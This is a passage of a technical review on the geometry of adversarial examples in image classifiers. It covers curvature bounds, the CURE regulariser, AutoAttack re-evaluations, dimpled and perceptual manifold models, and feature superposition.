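ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½rᵀMr

Here g is the gradient of the loss and M is its Hessian. The label changes when the loss reaches a threshold t, which is log 2, or about 0.69, for two classes and the cross-entropy loss. The margin c = t − ℓ(x) is the increase in loss that an attack needs. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of M, and u the corresponding direction, with length 1. If ν is positive, the shortest perturbation r* that changes the label in this model satisfies

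(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

The lower bound holds because a step of length α raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να². Setting this equal to c and solving for α gives the bound. For the upper bound, the attacker moves along u in whichever direction raises the loss more. A step of length α then raises the loss by |g·u|α + ½να², and the upper bound is the α at which this increase equals c.

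The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. In that case, the distance to the boundary depends on the gradient, the curvature and the margin as follows:

| Gradient length | Largest curvature ν | Margin c | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
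| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.00 |

With the gradient and margin fixed, more curvature brings the boundary closer. But the boundary can be just as close with no curvature as with a curvature of 100 if the gradient is five times as steep or the margin is small. Reducing the gradient helps little while the curvature stays high. At ν = 8, a gradient ten times smaller increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.25 to 0.34, whereas with no curvature it increases the distance tenfold.

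The sign of the curvature also matters. The lower bound depends on the largest eigenvalue, so directions in which the loss curves downwards can't reduce the bound. The same calculation for the score difference F shows that directions in which the boundary bends away from the image don't bring the boundary any closer. In this model, the negative mean curvature that Fawzi and colleagues found therefore doesn't make the classifier vulnerable, though a few positively curved directions can, as with universal perturbations.

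### A flat boundary that is too close

A flat boundary can lie much closer to the data than it needs to. Suppose all images of one class are at the point (1, 0) in a plane and all images of the other are at (−1, 0). The boundary x₁ = 0 separates them at a distance of 1 from each class. The boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 is just as flat and also classifies every image correctly, but it is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from each class.

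The second classifier gives a large weight to x₂, a direction in which the data don't vary. This weight doesn't reduce accuracy, but an attacker can exploit it. Flattening the boundary wouldn't help because it is already flat, so making the classifier robust requires rotating the boundary.

### The CURE regulariser

To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them adversarial examples. Their method, called CURE (curvature regularization), adds a penalty to the training loss:

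1. The ideal penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of M. This equals the average of ‖Mz‖² over Gaussian random vectors z, so nobody needs to compute the eigenvalues.
2. The product Mz is approximately the change in the gradient between x and x + hz, divided by a step length h.
3. Averaging over many random directions would be expensive, and only a few directions are strongly curved. CURE therefore uses a single direction for each image. It takes the sign of each component of the gradient and scales the resulting vector to length 1.
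4. The penalty is ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², multiplied by a constant that sets its weight against the ordinary loss.
5. Starting from an ordinary trained network, CURE minimises the loss plus the penalty for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, h rises from 0 to 1.5 during the first five.

(The paper gives pixel values from 0 to 255. On that scale, a step of length 1.5 would be about 300 times shorter than the attacks in the tests. If h refers to pixel values from 0 to 1 instead, the step changes each pixel by about 6.9/255, close to the limit of 8/255 in the tests, which seems more likely.)

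The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by accuracy under PGD. The limit per pixel was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 12/255 for SVHN.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28×10 | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 96.3% / 0.9% | 91.1% / 28.4% | 93% / 33% |

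CURE reached 83 to 90 per cent of adversarial training's robust accuracy. It needs two gradient computations per image at each training step, compared with around ten for training against a strong attack. Curvature fell steadily during the 20 epochs while robust accuracy rose, and the final curvature profile resembled that of the adversarially trained network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works because it reduces curvature.

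The experiment shows that training for a smoother loss can make a network more robust, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary's curvature. The linear classifier x₁ + 10x₂ has a flat boundary, but its loss still curves along the gradient, so CURE penalizes it, and the penalty grows with the weights. Reducing the weight on x₂ from 10 to 0 cuts the penalty sharply without reducing accuracy on the data. It also turns the boundary and moves it ten times further from the images. CURE can therefore make a classifier more robust by changing the direction and size of its gradient, even when the boundary is already flat. In deep networks too, CURE compares gradients along a direction close to the gradient itself, which is roughly perpendicular to the boundary.

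The penalty also squares the eigenvalues, so it treats positive and negative ones alike, although the bounds give a reason to reduce only the positive ones. Penalising only positive curvature along the boundary, while holding the size of the gradient fixed, would test the causal claim more directly.

### Stronger attacks and the size of the gradient

Many defences of that period seemed robust only because they made adversarial examples hard to find. CURE's robustness was genuine but smaller than first reported. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning, and retested published CIFAR-10 networks:

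| Defence | Originally reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| CURE, WideResNet-28×10 | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Local linearity regulariser | 52.8% | 52.8% |

The accuracy of some other defences fell sharply in the same test, one from 66.9 to 26.9 per cent and another from 31.4 per cent to zero. CURE's accuracy is low by current standards. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27 to 64 per cent under AutoAttack with the same limit.

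The local linearity regulariser in the last row comes from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. For any perturbation δ within the attacker's limit, they bound the change in loss by two terms:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ

The first is the change that the gradient at x predicts. The second, γ, is the largest error in that prediction for any perturbation within the limit, so it measures how far the loss is from linear over the whole range of the attack instead of at a single point. Their method searches for the perturbation with the largest error, then penalises both that error and the predicted change. When they reimplemented the competing methods on the same network with a smooth activation function, their strongest attack left CURE with 45.4 per cent accuracy, adversarial training with 48.8 per cent and their own method with 51.1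 per cent.

Qin and colleagues also found that curvature can hide vulnerability. Networks trained against attacks of only one or two steps had a γ around 10, while those trained against four or more steps had a γ around 0.1. When the loss is very irregular, its gradient is a poor guide for short attacks, so a weakly trained network can withstand them even though adversarial examples remain nearby. Flattening the loss removes this false protection as well as some real vulnerability, so measuring how much robustness a network has gained requires strong attacks.

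The other term in the bound, the gradient, can account for much of a classifier's robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient at unaltered images. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, the model was 51.6 per cent accurate, compared with 56.1 per cent for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Training with the penalty took about 60 per cent as much computation as adversarial training.

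This worked only with smooth activation functions. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the same penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, its accuracy on unaltered images fell sharply and it gained almost no robustness. With a smooth activation function instead, the network did nearly as well as with adversarial training. The quadratic model could explain why. A small gradient at the image protects it only if the gradient stays small nearby, and smooth activations make abrupt changes in the gradient less likely. The penalty may also have reduced the curvature, so the result doesn't completely separate the effects of gradient size and curvature.

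### Guarantees from bounded curvature

Low curvature has a clearer use in proofs of robustness. If a network's construction ensures that its curvature never exceeds some value L, then replacing ν with L in the lower bound above gives a guarantee that no attack shorter than that bound can succeed.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares such a guarantee with the usual one, which relies on a limit to how steep the network can be anywhere. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the gradient has length 1 at the image and at most 2 elsewhere. The usual method uses the maximum steepness everywhere, so it guarantees a distance of 0.5/2, or 0.25. With a curvature limit of 4, the gradient can only steepen gradually, and the guaranteed distance rises to 0.31. At a curvature limit of 8, the two methods guarantee the same distance, and above that the curvature method guarantees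 less.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived a limit on curvature that takes little enough computation to penalise during training. On MNIST, they could guarantee correct labels for 69.8 per cent of images with a two-layer network and 53.2 per cent with four layers. An established alternative, which tracks the range of values each unit can take, guaranteed about 45 per cent for both. The drop from two to four layers illustrates how such guarantees tend to become looser as a network gets deeper.

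For robustness, the relevant curvature is that of the difference between two class scores. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) proves a robustness bound that uses this curvature and notes that the individual scores may curve sharply as long as their difference doesn't. The definition of boundary curvature also uses only the difference.

Some recent work reduces input curvature for other purposes. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, penalises how quickly derivatives with respect to the input grow as their order increases. On MNIST and a two-dimensional toy problem, this achieved similar accuracy to a standard method for smoothing a network's dependence on its weights, with flatter geometry and better-calibrated confidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) aims to stabilise explanations of which pixels mattered.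 It relies on how ordinary training limits curvature with respect to the weights, which the paper links to input curvature.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on surface area

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derive a reason for adversarial training to flatten boundaries that doesn't depend on a quadratic approximation of the loss. They consider two classes and an adversary who can move every input by up to ε. Without the adversary, the best boundary runs where the two classes are equally dense. The adversary can turn every correctly classified input within ε of the boundary into an error. For small ε, the number of these inputs is proportional to ε times the area of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data there. The best classifier against this adversary therefore approximately minimises the ordinary error plus ε times the weighted area.

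A surface loses area by moving towards the side on which it is convex, as a sphere does when it shrinks. Let n be the normal pointing out of the region of class 1, and count curvatures κᵢ as positive where that region is locally convex. As ε increases from zero, the best boundary moves along n at the rate

v = −(∇ρ·n + ρΣκᵢ) / ((w₀∇ρ₀ − w₁∇ρ₁)·n)

where w₀ρ₀ and w₁ρ₁ are the densities of the two classes, weighted by how common each class is, and ρ is their sum. The first term in the numerator moves the boundary towards places with less data. The second moves it according to its mean curvature. The denominator is large where one class quickly gives way to the other, and the boundary hardly moves there. (The printed formula has the subtraction in the denominator reversed, which would make a sphere grow. A condition in one of the paper's theorems and its worked example both fit the order given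 here.)

In the worked example, the data are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and the share of class 0 rises in proportion to the distance from the centre. The best boundary without an adversary is a sphere of radius 0.5. With an adversary, its radius initially shrinks d − 1 times as fast as ε grows, so in three dimensions an ε of 0.01 reduces the radius to about 0.48.

For larger ε, a smooth optimal boundary must satisfy

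w₁ρ₁(x − εn)∏|1 − εκᵢ| = w₀ρ₀(x + εn)∏|1 + εκᵢ|

These products also give the volume facing each side of a patch in the selection argument. The condition balances the class 1 data at distance ε on one side of the patch against the class 0 data at distance ε on the other. In the input space of CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.2 and a curvature of 0.01 in every direction, the products differ by a factor of about 216,000, so the bulge would stay in place only if class 1 were that many times as dense on its side as class 0 is on the other. Unless the densities are that unequal, the sum of the curvatures must be close to zero.

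Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, prove a more complete version for a modified training scheme. The scheme starts with the best ordinary classifier and repeatedly updates it against an adversary with a small ε. Each update penalises changes to labels more heavily the further they are from the current boundary. As ε goes to zero, the sequence of boundaries converges to a surface that moves according to its mean curvature and the density of the data, at least until it first develops a singularity, such as pinching off. Without the distance weighting, a smooth boundary wouldn't move when ε is small.

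### The predicted effect on the sign

The surface-area theory predicts that adversarial training brings mean curvature closer to zero without favouring either sign. A boundary that bulges towards an image should therefore retreat, while one that bends around the image should move closer to it. Fawzi and colleagues found a bulge near almost every image, so the boundary should move away from almost every image. The density term usually has the same effect, because there are more data near the images than between the classes. This fits the slices in which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the boundary move further away and become flatter.

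It isn't clear whether negative signs would become less common, because flatter patches weaken the selection effect but a greater distance to the boundary strengthens it. Repeating the sign test on adversarially trained networks would provide new evidence.

Reducing the boundary's area doesn't necessarily remove the directions that universal perturbations exploit. A patch with 20 principal curvatures of +1 and 20 of −1 has a mean curvature of zero, so the theory doesn't predict that it will move where the density is even. An attacker could still use the 20 directions of positive curvature.

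The theory's assumptions also fit photographs poorly. Bungert and colleagues assume that the data density stays above some positive value everywhere in the space, but the space between photographs of cats and trucks is almost empty. In the problem with two concentric spheres, any separating surface that stays at least ε from both has no adversarial errors, whether it is smooth or crumpled, so flattening it would not lower the penalty. Some flattening could then result from robustness instead of causing it. For example, moving the boundary from a distance of 0.2 to a distance of 1 from an image lowers the 1/r limit on positive curvature from 5 to 1.

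## Feature-space geometry and vulnerability

Because the last layer of a standard classifier is linear, any curvature in the decision boundary must come from the earlier layers, which turn pixels into features. Most research on learned representations and adversarial examples is about why the boundary is so close to the inputs, and many of the explanations apply equally to a flat boundary.

### Units that switch off

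In a ReLU network, the boundary bends only at creases, where some unit switches on or off. As before, F is the other class's score minus the score of the image's own class. Near the crease, F is a linear function plus c times the unit's output, where c is the amount by which F changes when that output rises by 1. If c is positive, the unit raises the other class's score relative to that of the image's own class, and the boundary bends around the image. If c is negative, the unit lowers that relative score, and the boundary bulges towards the image.

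For example, suppose the image is at the origin of a plane and two units compute max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), whose sum is |x₂|. If both outputs count toward the image's own class, F could be x₁ − 1 − |x₂|. The boundary x₁ = 1 + |x₂| is then a wedge pointing at the image, and its tip is the nearest boundary point, at distance 1. If both outputs count toward the other class, the boundary could be x₁ = 1 − |x₂|, which folds around the image. The nearest points are then on its flat sides, at distance 0.71, rather than on the crease.

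A nearest boundary point can therefore lie on a crease only if the unit that switches there favours the image's own class. This is the selection effect in terms of units. It suggests that, at a bulge, the shortest attack turns off evidence for the image's own class and a random step sideways turns some of it back on. No one appears to have tested this inference from the geometry. A test could list the units close to switching at each nearest boundary point and check whether most of them favour the image's own class, without computing second derivatives.

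### Codimension

Photographs vary in far fewer directions than the input space has. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models the data as lying on a k-dimensional surface, or manifold, in d-dimensional space, and calls d − k the codimension. If the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 directions, their codimension is about 3,050.

To resist every perturbation up to length ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the data. Even if the data have only k dimensions, the tube has all d dimensions of the input space, and training examples cover very little of it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that for a fixed number of examples, the share of the tube within ε of an example goes to zero as the codimension, d − k, grows. For data on a flat two-dimensional sheet, with examples on a grid just dense enough for their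 ε-balls to cover the sheet, their bound on this share is about π/d, or 0.1 per cent in the input space of CIFAR-10. This is because nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, and a ball around an example reaches that surface only in directions perpendicular to the sheet.

In experiments on two circles of radius 1 and 3 in a plane, ordinary networks became steadily easier to attack as added coordinates that were always zero increased the codimension. Unless training also penalises large weights, the first-layer weights attached to these coordinates keep their random starting values, which an attacker can use. Gradient descent doesn't change them because each weight's gradient is a multiple of its input, which is zero.

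Many small weights on unused coordinates can together bring a boundary much closer to the data. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight of 1 on the one useful coordinate and 0.1 on each of 3,050 unused ones. Its boundary is flat and makes no errors on the data, but it is only 0.18 times as far from the data as it would be without the small weights. Codimension can therefore explain why a boundary is close, but it doesn't determine which way the boundary bends.

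High codimension isn't enough to cause vulnerability either. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, stayed almost perfectly accurate on the attacked points at every codimension. The attacks targeted the networks rather than this classifier, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier is correct throughout the tube if the training examples are dense enough. The required density depends on the dimension of the data, not the dimension of the input space.

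They also measured how close the attacks on the networks came to being perpendicular to the data. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the share for random directions:

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

Attacks clearly tend to move points off the data manifold when its codimension is low. When the codimension is high, almost every direction leads off the manifold, and the angles no longer show a bias toward off-manifold directions.

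### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that the boundary runs very close to the images. If the images are red and blue points on a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, the boundary in this model is a second, nearly horizontal sheet that dips slightly below the red points and rises slightly above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between red and blue clusters.

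Training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary first moves close to the sheet of images, usually quickly, and then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The network also develops steep gradients perpendicular to the sheet, so shallow dimples are enough for confident labels. An attacker crosses the boundary by moving a short distance perpendicular to the sheet, away from all real images, which would explain why the perturbation looks like noise instead of like the other class.

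The model also explains a puzzling experiment from 2019, in which researchers trained a network only on adversarial examples, each labeled with the wrong class that the attack had targeted. The network still classified ordinary test images well. Suppose the attacked network's boundary passes a distance ε below a cat image. The attack moves the image down by 2ε, and the new network learns to label that point "guacamole". The new boundary must pass above that point, and if it is about ε above, the original image is again on the "cat" side.

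Shamir and colleagues trained small networks on two- and three-dimensional data and saw both phases directly. The evidence from real images is weaker. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. But the untrained network's boundary was already close to the images, so it had little distance left to move in the first phase.

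They also tested whether attacks leave the image manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They then took the manifold's tangent plane near each test image. The table compares the length of an attack with the length of its component along this plane, and gives the ratio of these lengths expected for random directions. The last column shows how much longer the attack became when they confined it to the plane.

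| Dataset | Dimensions of the plane | Length ÷ length along the plane | Same ratio, random directions | Confined attack ÷ free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 3.68 | 7.0 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 5.59 | 4.9 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.70 |

The attacks are mostly perpendicular to the manifold. They are more perpendicular than random directions on CIFAR-10, but less so on MNIST and ImageNet. The last column adds little to the ratio in the third column, because the two would be equal if the boundary were flat and they are within about 11 per cent of each other. This suggests that the boundary is nearly flat over these distances.

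The approximation of the manifold is also rough. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, about 26 times the length of the free attack. Their mean squared error implies a distance of only about 0.55, but this is still longer than the attack. The plane they measured may therefore have a different orientation from the manifold at the image. They leave open why attacks on one network often work on others.

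### The sign that the dimples predict

A dimple in the decision boundary bends around its image. The boundary is furthest from the image directly below it and gets closer on either side, so the model predicts positive curvature, seen from the image, in the directions along which images vary. It makes no prediction for the thousands of other directions along the boundary. The three-dimensional picture does not show these other directions, because a two-dimensional sheet of images in three-dimensional space has only one direction perpendicular to it.

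The prediction can therefore be true even when the mean curvature is negative. Suppose the boundary lies 0.3 below a CIFAR-10 image and rises to the image's level 5 units away in each of 20 directions. By the κt²/2 rule, its curvature in those directions is 0.024, which adds only 0.00016 to the average over all 3,071 directions. In the selection calculation, a 97 per cent bias came from a mean curvature of 0.0028. A slight negative curvature in the other directions would therefore make the mean negative.

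Bell and colleagues list the dimple model among theories in which high curvature or sharp corners are essential. Shamir and colleagues describe nearly the opposite, because in their model steep gradients allow the boundary to bend gently. The model does predict more bending after adversarial training, because they think this training mainly deepens the dimples. In the example, a dimple of depth 1 with the same width would have a curvature of 0.08.

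This is compatible with the flatter boundaries that other researchers found after adversarial training, because they measured curvature along random directions, which have almost no component along the data. Measuring curvature along the data directions before and after adversarial training would test the prediction.

### Training gradients to follow the data

If adversarial attacks work by moving inputs off the data manifold, a network whose gradients lie along the manifold might resist them. Bell and colleagues tested this on a version of MNIST with an exactly known manifold. They projected every digit onto 28 principal components, the directions in which the digits vary most, so all the data lay in a flat subspace. The images remained legible, and a simple network labelled 92 per cent of them correctly.

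They then added a penalty to the training loss equal to a constant times

‖g‖ / ‖g_M‖

where g is the gradient with respect to the input and g_M is its projection onto the subspace. The ratio is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in the subspace and grows as the gradient turns away from it. They trained four networks with two hidden layers of 1,568 units: one with ordinary training, one with the penalty, one with adversarial training and one with both.

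The penalty aligned the gradients as intended but made the network only slightly more robust. Bell and colleagues consider the gain against PGD too small to call the network robust. Adversarial training helped far more, although it aligned the gradients slightly less. Alignment therefore can't be the main reason adversarial training works. Using both methods gave a further gain against one-step attacks but not against PGD.

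Curvature may explain why the gain was so small. The penalty controls the gradient only at the data, and if the gradient turns a short distance away, a multi-step attack can follow it out of the subspace. Bell and colleagues similarly suggest that a linear model of the manifold protects only against linear attacks. Another weakness is that the penalty depends on the gradient's direction but not its size, so a network can reduce the ratio by increasing the gradient's component along the data, which brings the boundary closer.

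### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all valid images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class, clipping the pixels to their valid range, until the probability passes 0.9.

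They measure the dimension of these samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal components:

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

If the variance is equal in m directions and zero in all others, the ratio is m. The second method, two nearest neighbours, compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In n dimensions, the typical ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/n), which is 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.001 for 500. With a realistic number of samples, this method underestimates the dimension when it is high, so its results are lower limits.

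For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the second method gave at least 500. For the photographs in a class, the two methods gave about 10 and 20. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that the gap causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image. Each photograph of a dog would then have an image nearby that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

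To show how dimension affects distance, they model the manifold as a filled ellipsoid with n dimensions in a space of D dimensions. Its centre is a random point in the cube of valid images. For another random point, the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is about

(D − n)/6 + max(0, √(n/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The derivation has three steps:

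1. A uniform random coordinate between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference between the point and the centre has variance 1/6.
2. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − n directions, and these contribute (D − n)/6 to the squared distance.
3. In the other n directions, the difference has a length of about √(n/6). The formula treats the ellipsoid as a ball of radius R, so only the part of this length beyond R counts.

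With semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a very thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives only 11 for the second case because it replaces the ellipsoid with a ball. The model reproduces the trend but not the size of adversarial perturbations. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas DeepFool crosses the boundary of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at a distance of about 0.3.

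### Eighteen networks and CLIP

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 published CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from zero to more than 70 per cent. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, although no one had trained them to reduce dimension. The lowest participation ratios were about 250, still far above those of photographs.

The squared distance from random noise to the manifold followed the same pattern, rising from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but closely correlated with those from noise. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, and robust networks again had lower ratios.

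Most of the samples look like static, but in the most robust network shown, samples of horses, dogs and deer are recognisable. These classes have participation ratios of only 140, 133 and 80.

The result also holds for CLIP, which learns to match images with captions instead of choosing from fixed classes. Here the manifold consists of images whose similarity to a caption is at least 0.6, about twice the usual similarity between a photograph and a simple caption. At full resolution, the participation ratio was above 135,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. A caption of random letters gave the same result as real captions, so the high dimension does not depend on the caption's meaning.

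### Dimension and volume

A set can have a high dimension and still have little volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 2 has about 10⁹²⁵ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. The perceptual manifolds of the ten CIFAR-10 classes can't overlap, since only one class can have a probability above 0.9, so they can't each fill most of the space, even if each has a participation ratio of 3,060. Noise tests around photographs also show that wrong labels take up very little of the nearby volume, but sets with little volume can still come close to almost every point.

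Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a sufficiently small change to any of its images leaves the probability above 0.9. The set of images that a person would recognise as a cat also has full dimension, since very faint noise doesn't hide the cat. Photographs are a small sample of that set, so comparing them with everything a network accepts exaggerates the difference between people and networks.

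The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across dimensions, which depends on where sampling starts. For N samples of white noise in D dimensions, it is about D/(1 + D/N). Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples, for which this formula gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. Their results for ordinary networks are almost the same, so the samples kept nearly all the spread of the noise they started from. The high ratios mainly reflect how little the noise had to change before the network became confident.

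The link between dimension and distance across the 18 networks is therefore partly built into the method. A sample keeps the dimension of the noise after a short path, but a long path can reduce it. The threshold of 0.9 adds to the effect because it is much stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Robust networks typically give only 60 to 70 per cent probability even to photographs they label correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95 per cent. Repeating the comparison with other starting images, and with thresholds adjusted to each network's usual confidence, would show how much of the link remains.

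### A convex region seen from outside

The surface of a convex region bends away from every point outside it. If the set of confident "cats" is a large convex region, as in the ellipsoid model, and a dog photograph lies just outside, the nearest part of the surface is negatively curved as seen from the photograph. Salvatore and colleagues don't discuss this consequence of their model. A ball with the root-mean-square radius of their full-dimensional ellipsoid, about 19, has a curvature of −0.05 in every direction as seen from the photograph.

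This agrees with the measured sign, but it is an inference from a toy model. The surface is where the probability reaches 0.9, beyond the decision boundary. The two surfaces bend the same way if they are close together and nearly parallel, which may not be true everywhere. Blends of photographs also show that whole class regions aren't convex in large networks, but convexity near the points where the regions come closest to photographs would be enough to explain the sign of the curvature.

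### Flat regions beyond the boundary

Many adversarial examples end up where the loss has almost no curvature, which might seem to conflict with a curved boundary. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights of the last layer. For a single input, this relative sharpness is

‖w‖² · Σŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · Σφᵢ²

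where w contains the last layer's weights, ŷⱼ is the probability of class j, and φᵢ is the value of feature i just before the last layer.

They measured this quantity during PGD attacks on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. It rose, peaked where the predicted label changed, and then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. They call the flat region beyond that peak the "Uncanny Valley" because the network is confident and stable there but wrong.

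The middle factor in the formula explains the pattern. With two classes, it equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either class. It falls from 0.5 at the boundary to 0.002 when the network is 99.9 per cent confident. The true label doesn't appear in the formula, so sharpness can't distinguish a confident error from a confident correct answer.

A linear classifier would show the same peak and valley, even though its boundary is flat. The valley is therefore compatible with any boundary shape, for three reasons:

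- Relative sharpness concerns changes to the weights, whereas boundary curvature concerns changes to the input.
- PGD continues past the boundary, while boundary curvature describes only the points where two scores are equal. A DeepFool example stops near the peak, before the valley.
- Low curvature isn't the same as a low slope. At a confident error, the loss is almost a straight ramp, and its slope with respect to the score of the true class is close to its maximum.

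Walter and colleagues also showed that sharpness can change while the boundary stays where it is. They multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the network more confident and the loss flatter around most images, so the loss barely rose during a weak attack until it suddenly jumped. But rescaling the scores doesn't change any label, so every adversarial example remained. Consistent with this, their theory bounds the rise in loss only over a distance that grows as sharpness falls but never exceeds a fixed value, even at zero sharpness.

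### Features that share directions

Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which forces the features to share directions. This is called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, reads scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 features. If feature j has direction vⱼ, of length 1, and features have strengths aᵢ, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σaᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all other features. The sum is interference. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly and make their interference add up.

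In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied a linear network that compresses evidence for many classes into fewer dimensions and then reads out the scores. Suppose there are seven classes with one input each, and their directions are evenly spaced in a plane. Consider an input with 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. If the seven directions were perpendicular, which needs seven dimensions, the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted label would have length 0.71. In the plane it has length 0.23, and it alters the inputs of unrelated classes as well. This shorter perturbation doesn't change the true label, because another class has more evidence only after a perturbation of at least 0.71.

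This network is linear from input to score, so its boundaries are flat in input space as well as in feature space. Superposition can therefore make a classifier vulnerable without any curvature. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

They derived the best attack for this network and found that PGD's perturbations matched it closely, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weak evidence for superposition because the derived attack is just one class's input weights minus another's, which is the direction in which any linear classifier is easiest to attack. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the attack formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

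Their results on transfer are more informative. Correlations in the inputs restrict how features can share directions, so networks trained on similar data can arrange their features in similar ways. As the arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5 to 98 per cent. This offers an answer to the question the dimpled manifold model leaves open. In vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output, attacks also had the structure expected from the class directions.

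In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but the resulting networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features must matter too. Gorton and Lewis describe their measure of superposition as "features per dimension", but they divide the sum of the squared weights by n, their symbol for the number of features, when dividing by the 20 dimensions would match that description.

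No one can yet adjust superposition directly in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, and expected larger errors where there is more superposition. The errors were smaller for more robust networks, which is consistent with less superposition. Gorton and Lewis know of no other change that would produce this result, but robust networks may ignore fine detail, which could make their activations simpler and easier to rebuild even with the same amount of superposition.

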